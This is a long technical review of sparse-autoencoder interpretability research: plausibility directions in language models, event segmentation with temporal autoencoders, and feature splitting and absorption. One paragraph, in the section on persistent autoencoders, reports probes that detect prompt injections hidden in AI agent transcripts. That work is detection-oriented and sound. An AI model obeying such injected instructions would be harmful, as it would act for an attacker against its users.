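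The new sentences came from other datasets and were odd for different reasons. Some described biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with wings, while the original items mostly broke laws of physics. In five models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families, the vectors separated every pair of categories tested at least as well as sentence probability did. Results were mixed in smaller models.

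In the most demanding tests, simple word associations don't give the right answer. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" differ only in word order, which averaged static vectors ignore. Another test pairs a sensible sentence with a less sensible one whose words are more closely related, such as a traveller or a microscope funding scientific research. Sentence probability was consistently higher for the microscope. The difference vectors worked reliably on both tests, which is good evidence that they reflect more than word association.

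The vector separating impossible from inconceivable events had no such test, because none of the additional datasets contained both kinds. The evidence for it comes only from the original 70 sets. In those sets, every inconceivable description ends in an abstract word such as "yesterday" or "sigh", and Lepori and colleagues took the activation at the full stop right after that word. The vector might measure little more than whether the last word names a physical thing.

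### Agreement with people

Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict how people would classify an event. They calculated each sentence's value along three vectors (probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable) and fitted a logistic regression to the share of people who chose each category. The predictions were closer to people's answers than predictions from sentence probability, from random directions or from the directions along which activations vary most. These examples, which the researchers selected, are from Gemma-2-9B:

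| Someone is about to … | People who called it possible (%) | Predicted from the vectors (%) | Predicted from sentence probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

The vectors place staying awake for five days between categories, and people disagree about how to classify it. This is a fair test because the researchers built the vectors from other sentences. The results on the original four categories are less independent because the vectors came from the same descriptions that people had classified.

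Values along the probable–improbable vector also correlated with people's ratings of how likely an event was. Values along the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with ratings of how easily people could picture a sentence and how much it made them think of physical objects and places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may separate the impossible from the inconceivable by trying to imagine the event. But the same correlation would appear if the vector distinguished concrete nouns from words like "yesterday", which are harder to picture.

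To test whether the vectors affect output, the researchers scaled them up five times and added them to the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with words like "spoon". It produced "new song" and "snake" when steered towards the impossible, and "smile" when steered towards the inconceivable. As expected, the unsteered model gave the continuations lower and lower probability as the steering went from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They compared steering only with no steering, and adding a large random vector might also produce odd text.

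### A value for a description

Even a perfect plausibility vector would not represent a particular event, because it gives each description a number, and unrelated events can have the same number. "Alice cleaned a car" and "Bob chilled a drink using ice" are both highly probable, so they would get about the same number. The vector would also hardly distinguish "The lawyer saved the author" from "The author saved the lawyer", since both are plausible.

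The vectors separate "the teacher bought the laptop" from "the laptop bought the teacher", so the model must use some information about who did what to estimate plausibility. But that estimate need not preserve the roles, just as a dive's score depends on the diver's movements but doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct them.

Whether an event is plausible is also different from whether it happened. Staying awake for five years is impossible in our world, but a princess in a fairy tale might do it. Lepori and colleagues used isolated sentences, so their results don't show whether the vectors reflect a story's own rules. If the dog bites Alice on Monday and again on Friday, the two bites are equally plausible and belong to the same category. A model with only that information couldn't tell which bite sent her to hospital.

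## Can features show where one event ends and another begins?

To distinguish Monday's bite from Friday's, a model needs some record of where each event starts and ends. Event segmentation is the task of dividing a text into its events. A description of a bite may span one sentence or twenty, so any record of it has to last for many tokens and then change. A standard sparse autoencoder encodes each token's activation separately, but researchers have recently built versions that use the surrounding text.

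### An assumption hidden in the loss

The usual training loss for a text of T tokens adds up one reconstruction error and one penalty per token:

loss = Σₜ (‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ‖zₜ‖₁)

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that this sum contains an assumption about time. In Bayesian terms, minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable latent values. The penalty then acts as a prior, meaning the probability of those values before one takes the activations into account. Because the penalties add up over tokens, the prior is a product:

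P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λ‖z₁‖₁) × … × e^(−λ‖z_T‖₁)

A product with one factor per token means that the tokens are independent. If a latent for the dog is active on twenty tokens, the penalty is the same whether those tokens are consecutive or scattered through the story. A TopK autoencoder also gives every token the same number of active latents, however much has happened by that point.

The proof concerns what the loss rewards. It doesn't show that latents can't persist, since each activation already contains information from earlier text.

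Real activations at different positions in a text are far from independent. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many directions the activations at a given position use, and found that the number rises as a text goes on. It stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions. They also found that, with a context of 500 tokens, weighted sums of the preceding activations could account for up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance.

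The comparison with the baseline that Lubana and colleagues plot matters more than the 80 per cent alone. An activation in Gemma-2-2B, one of their models, has 2,304 entries. If variance were spread evenly over them, 500 random directions would account for about 22 per cent of it. Real variance is less evenly spread, so unrelated text could well account for more. Even a large difference from the baseline would show only that activations depend on their context, which includes the topic and style of the whole document as well as the current event.

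### A predicted part and a new part

Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each activation in two:

hₜ ≈ D pₜ + D nₜ

D is a dictionary of directions, pₜ is the code predicted from context, and nₜ is the code for what is new. The method

1. encodes the current and earlier activations with the dictionary;
2. uses an attention layer to compare the current activation with the earlier ones, and averages the earlier codes, giving more weight to those that match, to get pₜ;
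3. subtracts D pₜ from hₜ;
4. encodes the remainder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder to get nₜ.

Only nₜ has to be sparse, and only nₜ is assumed to be independent. At "screamed" in "The dog bit Alice. She screamed", pₜ might represent Alice and the dog, and nₜ the scream. Calling pₜ "predicted" is slightly misleading, because the current activation helps to choose which earlier codes are averaged. pₜ is the part of the current activation that can be reconstructed from earlier codes, not a forecast made in advance.

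On simple stories, the method explained 73 per cent of the variance in Gemma's activations, about as much as autoencoders that set the number of active latents for each token (TopK, 71 per cent) or for a whole batch of tokens (BatchTopK, 72 per cent). The predicted part made up 76 per cent of the reconstruction by length, but on its own it explained only 11 per cent of the variance, compared with 64 per cent for the new part. The predicted part seems mostly to describe what stays the same from one token to the next.

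To check this, Lubana and colleagues separated the activations into slow-changing and fast-changing parts and compared each with the codes. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the similarities between tokens in one representation match those in another.

| | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | New code | Predicted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow part | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
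| Fast part | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The standard autoencoders capture some of the slow part but more of the fast part. When Lubana and colleagues clustered the tokens of a story by their codes, the standard codes mostly grouped copies of the same word, such as every "and". The predicted codes grouped neighbouring tokens into what looked like events.

### Fifty stories with sudden changes

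For a larger test, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories, mostly under 150 tokens long, in which one event suddenly changes to another. GPT-5 also labelled the events, and the researchers checked that the labels matched their own intuitions. They then subtracted the average code and computed the cosine similarity for pairs of tokens from the same event and pairs from different events.

The predicted codes were substantially more similar within events than across them. The new codes and the standard autoencoders generally gave low similarity both within and across events. The ReLU autoencoder was a partial exception, since its maps for individual stories showed high similarity almost everywhere, which is no more useful for finding boundaries. Results on Llama-3.1-8B looked much the same, although the autoencoders for that model had not finished training.

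However, two tokens in the same event are usually also closer together in the text. If a story has two events of 50 tokens each, pairs within an event are 17 tokens apart on average, while pairs across the boundary are 50 apart. Suppose a code drifts steadily, so that the similarity of two tokens is 1 − distance/100. The average similarity is then 0.83 within events and 0.50 across them, even though the code changes no faster at the boundary than elsewhere. A fair comparison would use pairs the same distance apart, such as ten tokens, with some pairs inside one event and others spanning a boundary. The published procedure doesn't match pairs by distance.

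The method also builds in some smoothness, because pₜ is an average of earlier codes and neighbouring tokens can average over nearly the same ones. Two observations count against pure drift, however. The similarity maps show square blocks, whereas steady drift would produce a band that fades gradually away from the diagonal. The learned attention weights also form blocks, whereas a plain average would weight all the earlier text equally. But the stories were written to change abruptly, so a new block may begin because the place and vocabulary have changed.

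Lubana and colleagues also tested garden-path sentences, which readers misread at first. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. They measured how similar the average codes of the subject, verb and object were to one another in 50 such sentences and in 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". These similarities differed greatly between the two versions with the standard autoencoders but hardly changed with the predicted codes. In individual examples, the predicted codes grouped "man" with "the boat" rather than with "old".

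They conclude that the predicted codes reflect the correct parse. Stable similarities are weak evidence for this, since a slowly changing code may not distinguish the two versions. The activation at "man" also can't depend on "the boat", which comes later. The grouping can show that later codes resemble the one at "man", but not that the model had resolved the parse by that word.

### A timescale for each feature

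Temporal feature analysis puts all slowly changing information into one code. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) instead gives each latent its own learned duration.

They began with standard autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and measured how strongly activations pointed in a latent's direction after it had been active. In natural documents, this signal was still above its usual level 512 tokens later. In a control made of sentences from different documents, it fell to about zero well before that. The information therefore persists in the activations because the document continues, although the standard autoencoder's code at each token doesn't show it.

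In their own autoencoder, each latent has a state s that mixes its previous state with its current value a:

sₜ = λsₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

The decoder rebuilds the activation from these states, and training sets a λ between 0 and 0.999 for each latent. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty weight.) After training, most latents are fast and a few are slow.

After a latent stops being active, each token multiplies its state by λ. Among the slow Gemma latents that Luo and colleagues list as examples, the highest λ is 0.918, for a latent that responds to cosmology. At that rate, half of the state is gone after about 8 tokens and 99 per cent after about 50. The state can last through a long passage only if the latent keeps becoming active again, which will happen if the passage keeps returning to cosmology.

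The slowness is also partly a product of the formula, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They scored smoothness by the largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores are smoother. In Gemma, the states of the slowest 1 per cent of latents scored 0.034, but their values before averaging scored 0.263, making them less smooth than standard autoencoders, which scored 0.14 to 0.15.

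The slow latents appear to follow mainly topic. The researchers spliced together exam questions from different subjects, such as astronomy and European history, and trained a probe to identify the current subject. The probe did nearly as well with the slowest latents as with latents chosen using the subject labels. The slow latents' states were similar within a subject and differed across the splices. This is a form of segmentation, but it may miss boundaries between events on the same topic. A story about a dog bite, for example, may keep to one subject through a walk, an attack and a trip to hospital. Slow latents are also active at punctuation and conjunctions more often than the frequency of those tokens would predict, so sentence structure may influence them.

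One experiment did concern an earlier event in a text. Luo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B transcripts of AI agents at work, some containing a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent retrieves). Up to 350 tokens after the injection, probes on the slow states detected it better than probes on the fast ones, whose performance fell towards chance. Pushing Gemma's activation along a direction built from the slow latents also made it more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether to flag the transcript.

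The steering result shows that the direction affects the model's answer. The probing result is harder to interpret because the autoencoder computes the running state and Gemma does not. A probe may find the injection in that state even when the current activation no longer contains it. Neither result shows that the latents mark where the injection ended.

### Coding a whole passage

A further option is to give up on single tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, average the activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and encode the average. They trained three kinds of autoencoder:

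- Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average it was given.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the language model processes separately.
- Joint-Chunk does both.

One control tested whether the code for a passage captures more than its vocabulary. The test used the code to find another passage from the same document, where the two shared at most a tenth of their distinct words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five in 77.0 per cent of cases, compared with 64.1 per cent for the best token-level autoencoder. This shows that the code captures more than shared words, but not that it captures events, because the result could reflect the topic that two passages from one document usually share.

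Wang and colleagues tested whether latents could detect backtracking, which is closer to a kind of event. A passage can describe backtracking without the usual cue "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", or use the word without any backtracking, as in "Please wait by the entrance". After such cues were removed from held-out passages, a Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66 per cent of the backtracking, while the token-level latents detected under 5 per cent. The Mean-Chunk latent also mostly stayed inactive on passages with the cue words but no backtracking. It seems to represent a kind of action across different wordings, as the standard of surviving rewording requires.

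None of these autoencoders can locate a boundary precisely, because Wang and colleagues fixed the chunk lengths in advance. If a chunk contains the end of the bite and the start of the ambulance ride, averaging mixes the two. Cross-Chunk's training goal also discourages segmentation. Encoding Alice and her injury, which both scenes share, helps predict the hospital scene from the park scene much more than encoding what makes them separate events.

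### Removing narrative features

The largest causal study, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026), examines whole stories. It used 13,530 short texts that a language model had scored for agency (how prominent the characters are), event sequencing and world building. Liu, Joshi and colleagues selected the sparse autoencoder latents whose average activity correlated at 0.5 or higher with the mean of the three scores. This gave 695 latents in GPT-2 Small, 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B.

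They then ablated these latents (removed their contribution) and compared the results with ablating the same number of random latents. On 394 texts with human scores, prediction loss rose more for more narrative texts, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86, compared with close to zero for random latents. In texts generated by Gemma, the score for event sequencing fell by 1.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.44 for random latents. For Llama, the corresponding drops were 1.20 and 0.11. When asked for a story, the ablated models sometimes wrote an explanation instead.

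The next table gives the change in accuracy relative to random ablation, in percentage points.

| Task | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for an English story | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Questions about personal narratives | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Elementary science questions | +2.6 | −0.3 |

The damage is therefore fairly specific to narrative, although random latents are a lenient control. Most latents are inactive on most texts, so removing a random set may remove very little, while Liu and colleagues chose the narrative latents because they are active on stories. A stricter comparison would remove random latents that are equally active on stories.

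To see whether event sequencing has latents of its own, Liu and colleagues sorted the latents by the score each correlated with best and ablated one group at a time. These are the changes in the scores of generated stories:

| Ablated group | Number of latents | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, agency | 1,016 | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 |
| Gemma, event | 549 | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 |
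| Gemma, world | 964 | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 |
| Llama, agency | 416 | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Llama, event | 414 | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| Llama, world | 381 | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Ablating the event latents hurt event sequencing more than the other two scores. In one example, Llama's story changed from a bicycle accident to a string of statements about a boy with a flat tyre, in which almost nothing happens. Yet ablating the agency latents hurt event sequencing even more. In Llama, the two groups of latents are nearly the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Stories may need characters before they can have a sequence of events.

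Some of the selected latents, including one in Gemma with a correlation of 0.86, have automatic labels for punctuation and the ends of sentences. The study also scored whole texts, so a latent that is active throughout a story would qualify as easily as one that changes between events.

### Event, topic or paragraph break?

Slow codes might follow several things that tend to change when an event ends. The four studies rule out some of them in part.

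| Possible explanation | Relevant control | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby tokens have similar codes | None in the story test of Lubana and colleagues | Token pairs at equal distances, within and across events |
| The codes follow topic | Luo and colleagues' shuffled and spliced texts, which suggest that slow latents do follow it | Several events within one topic |
| The codes follow scene vocabulary | Wang and colleagues' passages with few shared words or no cue words | Boundaries where the vocabulary stays the same |
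| The codes follow punctuation or paragraph breaks | None | The same story with its breaks moved or removed |

Separating these explanations requires texts for which they predict different results. If Alice walks the dog round the park, gets bitten at the gate and sits down on the grass to phone her brother, the events change while the place, the characters and much of the vocabulary stay the same. If the talk at a long dinner turns from football to taxes, the topic changes but the dinner continues. A representation of events should change at the bite but, at least on a coarse scale, not when the talk turns to taxes. Static word vectors averaged over a moving window would be a useful baseline because they can track only vocabulary.

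None of the four studies compared its codes with boundaries that people had marked in natural stories. Lubana and colleagues came closest, but they asked a model to write stories with sudden changes and then used the same model to label the boundaries. People may disagree about the boundaries in an ordinary story, partly because events contain other events. One reader may mark the bite as a separate event, while another counts it as part of the walk. Several readers would therefore have to mark each story, and their agreement with one another would set a realistic limit on how well any code could match their boundaries.

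A code that matched their marks would still need a causal test. Lubana and colleagues did not change activations in the stories, only in a separate task where the model read a random walk over a grid of nine words and had to predict a neighbouring word. Replacing the final activation's position in the grid changed the predictions as expected for four of the nine words. An equivalent test for a story would replace the predicted code after the bite with the one from before it and check whether the model continues as though the dog had not yet bitten anyone.

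## When is a non-compositional feature mistaken for an entity?

A sparse autoencoder can learn a latent that is active only for red triangles, even if the model represents them just by adding "red" to "triangle". The autoencoder's loss penalises active latents, and using one latent for the combination instead of two lowers the penalty. That latent can then be mistaken for the representation of an entity.

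### Six latents or nine

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Suppose that the model gives each of the six properties its own direction, with length one and at right angles to the others, and that the activation for an item is the sum of its colour and its shape:

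h = red + triangle

A factored dictionary has six latents, one for each property, and a pair dictionary has nine, one for each combination. Every latent's direction must have length one, so the "red triangle" latent has the direction (red + triangle)/√2 and must take the value √2 to reconstruct the item.

| | Factored dictionary | Pair dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 6 | 9 |
| Active latents per item | 2 | 1 |
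| Their values | 1 and 1 | √2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of values (the L1 penalty) | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all nine items exactly, so they differ only in their penalty, which is about 29% lower for the pair dictionary. The diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides by the same proportion. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but a pair latent uses only one of the k latents allowed to be active, while separate latents use two. An autoencoder with only six latents cannot have one for each of the nine pairs, so enlarging a dictionary can replace compositional latents with non-compositional ones.

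An ordinary encoder can compute the pair latent:

z = √2 × ReLU(red·h + triangle·h − 1)

The "red triangle" latent has an activation of √2 for a red triangle and 0 for a red square. But if the model represents a scene by adding its items together, the latent is also active for a scene with a red square and a blue triangle, because red·h and triangle·h are both 1 even though there is no red triangle. The latent detects that both properties are present, not that they belong to the same object, so it is not evidence that the model binds them.

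### A combination with no latent

The pair dictionary also fails on new combinations. Suppose that the training texts never mention a blue triangle, so the dictionary has no latent for it. The other eight latents can't rebuild blue + triangle exactly, for these reasons:

1. Each of the eight contains a colour other than blue, a shape other than triangle, or both.
2. If any of them has a positive value, the sum therefore contains some red, green, circle or square.
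3. Nothing can cancel this unwanted part, because no latent contains a negative amount of any property and ReLU rules out negative values.
4. An exact reconstruction would therefore need all eight values to be zero, but then the sum is zero too.

If negative values were allowed, the blue triangle could be rebuilt exactly as blue square plus red triangle minus red square. The closest non-negative sum uses equal amounts of blue circle, blue square, red triangle and green triangle, and leaves an error of a third of the blue triangle's squared length. The factored dictionary rebuilds the blue triangle without error from its latents for "blue" and "triangle", which it could learn from other items.

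The example depends on colour and shape always having the same strength. An activation of 1.5 red + 0.5 triangle has a different direction from red + triangle, so the "red triangle" latent alone would leave a squared error of 0.5. A pair latent is less useful when the two strengths vary more independently.

### Splitting and absorption

The same arithmetic applies to a general property and a more specific one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) give the example of punctuation in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose a model represents a comma as punctuation + comma, and does the same for full stops and question marks. A small dictionary may have one latent for all punctuation. A larger one can have a latent for each mark, with a direction that includes the shared "punctuation" part, which reduces the sparsity penalty for each mark from 2 to 1.41.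 After this change, called feature splitting, no latent is active on all punctuation, although the activations still contain the general property and a linear probe could detect it.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent survives with gaps. Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders of increasing size on a small model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily". The likely steps are these:

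1. The model represents "Lily" as female + Lily.
2. The larger dictionary has room for a latent that is active only on "Lily".
3. This latent takes the direction of the whole sum, so it rebuilds the "female" part as well.
4. The general latent is now redundant on "Lily" and would add to the penalty, so training makes it inactive there.

A researcher may wrongly conclude from the general latent that the model doesn't treat Lily as female. The researcher may also mistake the "Lily" latent for a record of a character, when part of its direction is a category that many characters share and the rest may be only the name.

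In *C2R*, a paper on reducing these defects, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out the saving in general. Let the general feature have strength z₁ and the specific one z₂, and let α be the share of the general feature that the specific latent takes over. Then

L1 penalty = (1 − α)z₁ + √((αz₁)² + z₂²)

If both strengths are 1, the penalty is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 when α is one half, and 1.41 with full absorption into the specific latent. Each further step of absorption lowers the penalty, so training can reach full absorption gradually. But the formula applies only if reconstruction stays exact. A latent has only one direction, so this requires the two strengths to keep the same proportion in every activation, as in the example with colours and shapes.

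### What an Einstein latent contains

Enlarging a dictionary also adds latents for things the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 Small by inserting latents from the larger into the smaller. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent supplied new information, and if it rose, the latent duplicated something already there. Latents with directions unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error. The larger dictionary had 657 of these, including one for "make sure". Most of the others were close to a latent in the smaller dictionary, and some were close to several, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square".

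To see whether such latents have parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. Its training examples were the 49,152 latent directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary, and its own dictionary had 2,304 entries. It rebuilt each direction from about four of them on average. These are three of its results:

| Latent | Parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists and their work, fame, outer space, things German, electricity, an initial capital E |
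| Rugby | Playing sport, leagues, Ireland, an initial R |
| Android | Phones, operating systems in general, cities in California |

As a check, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

The parts of the Einstein latent look like a mixture of facts, associations and spelling. A detector for a capital E reflects how Einstein's name is spelled rather than anything about him, and Californian cities are at most associated with Android. But a latent can have parts and still represent an entity. If a model has something like a mental file on Einstein, "scientist" and "German" belong in it. The result does show that the dictionary can contain a single entry where the model combines reusable parts. The same is true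 of the "actor as subject" latent in the autoencoder that Zhang and McCoy derived from tensor products.

The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The other 45 per cent may be noise, parts that a dictionary of 2,304 entries was too small to include, or something specific to each latent. If the Einstein latent has a component that no other scientist's latent shares, this method would probably leave it out, because a dictionary entry used by only one latent does little to reduce the total error.

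### A yellow shovel

If latents stand for separate properties, describing an object in more detail should add latents without removing any. A shovel doesn't become less of a shovel by being yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel", to which they added up to five adjectives. They recorded the latents active at the noun before and after, and computed

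share lost = (latents active only before) / (all latents active before)

Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the latents disappeared. This share rose with the number of adjectives and was often higher in later layers. The main results come from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, but other models, with up to 27 billion, showed broadly similar trends.

A TopK autoencoder has to lose latents in this test because its number of active latents is fixed, so each new one displaces another, though other kinds of autoencoder don't have this constraint. When Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations from known features, sufficiently large dictionaries came close to keeping the old latents and adding the new ones.

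A pair dictionary would produce such losses, since "yellow shovel" would replace "shovel". Absorption would too, but the researchers doubt that it is the main cause, because dictionaries designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses. They also checked whether the lost latents' directions had been present at earlier layers. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent had been, usually at the noun itself. At the layer where these latents disappeared, most had an input near zero at the noun rather than a strongly negative one, so the model doesn't seem to suppress them actively. Some of the information may have been used earlier and no longer be needed.

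Some of the loss may also be unrelated to shovels, since a latent for "noun straight after *a*" should become inactive when an adjective comes between the two words. Comparing "This is a shovel" with "This is also a shovel" would show how many latents change when the description of the object stays the same. Still, identifying an entity by its set of active latents is risky, because a change that leaves the object the same can replace half of the set.

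Bolik and colleagues grouped words by the latents they shared, and the groups matched human categories such as birds no better than groups based on the cosine similarity of activations. The amount of overlap in latents also had almost no correlation with people's judgments of how typical each member is of its category, such as a robin or a penguin among birds.

### Do the parts come back in larger dictionaries?

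In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue against the view that large dictionaries only ever divide features into narrower ones. If that view were right, there would be no reason to expect any latent to match a feature of the model. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K features, called atoms, from a fixed list. They prove that, if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, no other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer active latents. A smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many.

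The pair dictionary rebuilds every coloured shape with one active latent instead of two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coloured shapes don't meet its conditions. Red and triangle always have the same strength, and no item has two colours and no shape. Whether real dictionaries tend towards pairs or atoms therefore depends partly on how freely features vary in real text. Properties that rarely appear separately, such as many facts about one famous person, are the most likely to end up in a single latent.

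Peng and colleagues also prove, under similar assumptions, that larger dictionaries recover more atoms, starting with the most common. This should apply to both general and specific features, so a general latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. The next table shows the share of examples with each two-letter beginning that activated the "begins with *a*" latent in the Gemini dictionaries.

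| Latents in dictionary | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those cases. With 131,072, the dictionary had both the separate latents and a general latent without large gaps. Splitting may result mainly from forcing the autoencoder to use too few latents at once, rather than from the dictionary's size. The larger dictionaries could also use more latents at once, and the dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller ones use just as many.

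The theory also predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will have a match in every larger one. For dictionaries of 4,096 latents, this was true of 73 per cent in the Gemini model and 69 per cent in the Llama-based one, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. This standard is too loose to separate parts from combinations. In the coloured-shape example, "red" and "red triangle" have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so they would count as the same. When Peng and colleagues compared when the latents were active instead, 60 and 66 per cent had matches throughout. That is better evidence, since "red triangle" is inactive on most red things. (For the nine shapes, the correlation between the two would be only 0.5.)

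All this evidence comes from models that turn a whole text into one vector. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on residual streams next.

### Latents for things that occur together

Features that often occur together can also merge when they aren't parts of one object. In the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent was active on mathematical transformations, on electrical transformers, and on the question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which is about the Transformers films and toys. The largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. Peng and colleagues call the mixed latent a molecule and describe its direction as a weighted sum of the separate latents' directions.

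A non-compositional feature can be mistaken for an entity if its parts seldom occur apart. Suppose every training text about Rex mentions his red collar. A latent for Rex, a latent for red collars and a latent for the two together would all be active in the same texts, so a researcher could not tell from those texts which one the autoencoder had learned. The autoencoder could not separate the features either if they always appeared together in the same proportion. Separating them would require text in which Rex appears without his collar, both to train the dictionary and to interpret it.

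### Changing the loss

If the loss causes these defects, a different loss might reduce them. Bussmann and colleagues' remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, is named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders its latents and requires the early ones to rebuild the activation without the later ones:

loss = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over several values of m, such as 2,048, 6,144 and larger values up to 65,536. The full loss also has a small term that keeps latents in use. If the latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "Lily" is not, the latent for female words can't become inactive on "Lily" without making the reconstruction from the first 2,048 worse.

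Bussmann and colleagues compared this with a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token. They measured absorption by counting how often a latent that indicates a word's first letter was inactive on a word starting with that letter because a latent for that specific word activated instead. The rate fell from 0.49 with BatchTopK to 0.05, and the average number of latents needed to detect a letter fell from three to one. But the share of variance explained also fell, from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer.

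Jin and colleagues keep the ordinary reconstruction and add a penalty on pairs of latents with similar directions. For each latent i and its nearest neighbour j, the penalty is

cos²(i, j) × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared values over a whole batch of activations. Suppose a general feature is present in 100 activations and a specific one in 10 of them, all with strength 1. With no absorption, the term in brackets is √100 + √10 = 13.2. With full absorption, the general latent is active 90 times and the specific one has the value √2 ten times, so the term rises to √90 + √20 = 14.0. The ordinary L1 penalty would instead fall from 110 to 104. The squared cosine adds to the difference, since it is zero if the two directions are at right angles.

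Four kinds of autoencoder were trained on Gemma-2-2B with 100 active latents, in five runs each. OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalises similar directions regardless of how active the latents are.

| | Similarity to nearest latent | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Output preserved (1 = fully) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 |
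| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 |

The similarity column is meant to detect latents that represent combinations. In the coloured-shape example, it would be 0.5 for the pair dictionary, since "red triangle" and "red square" share a part, and 0 for the factored one. C2R and OrtSAE do best on this measure, and Matryoshka does best on absorption. The absorption rates for C2R and OrtSAE differ by less than their variation between runs. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Bussmann and colleagues, who allowed fewer active latents and trained on different text.

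First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is known, but they provide little evidence about entities. Jin and colleagues also ran a more relevant test, which measures whether latents can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. C2R did about as well on this test as the plain BatchTopK autoencoder, though it did better on two others, one that removes a misleading correlation and one that disturbs a single concept. A dictionary with fewer defects therefore doesn't guarantee better access to an entity's separate attributes.

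*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that Matryoshka dictionaries still contain redundant and combined latents. Its method repeatedly trains a dictionary of about 65,000 latents and keeps the few that contribute most to the model's predictions. It ran for seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two. Selected latents have an advantage in the next round because the method carries over their encoder weights unchanged. A list this short is also more likely to contain common, general features than features for individuals, who appear in few texts.

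### Parts that recombine, and units that may be real

Some groups of latents do behave like reusable parts. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) groups latents that are active together on a handful of prompts about countries. Some groups correspond to a country and others to a relation. Removing a group changed the model's output predictably, and strengthening one produced answers that fitted a different country or relation. Combining a country group with a relation group produced answers that reflected both changes.

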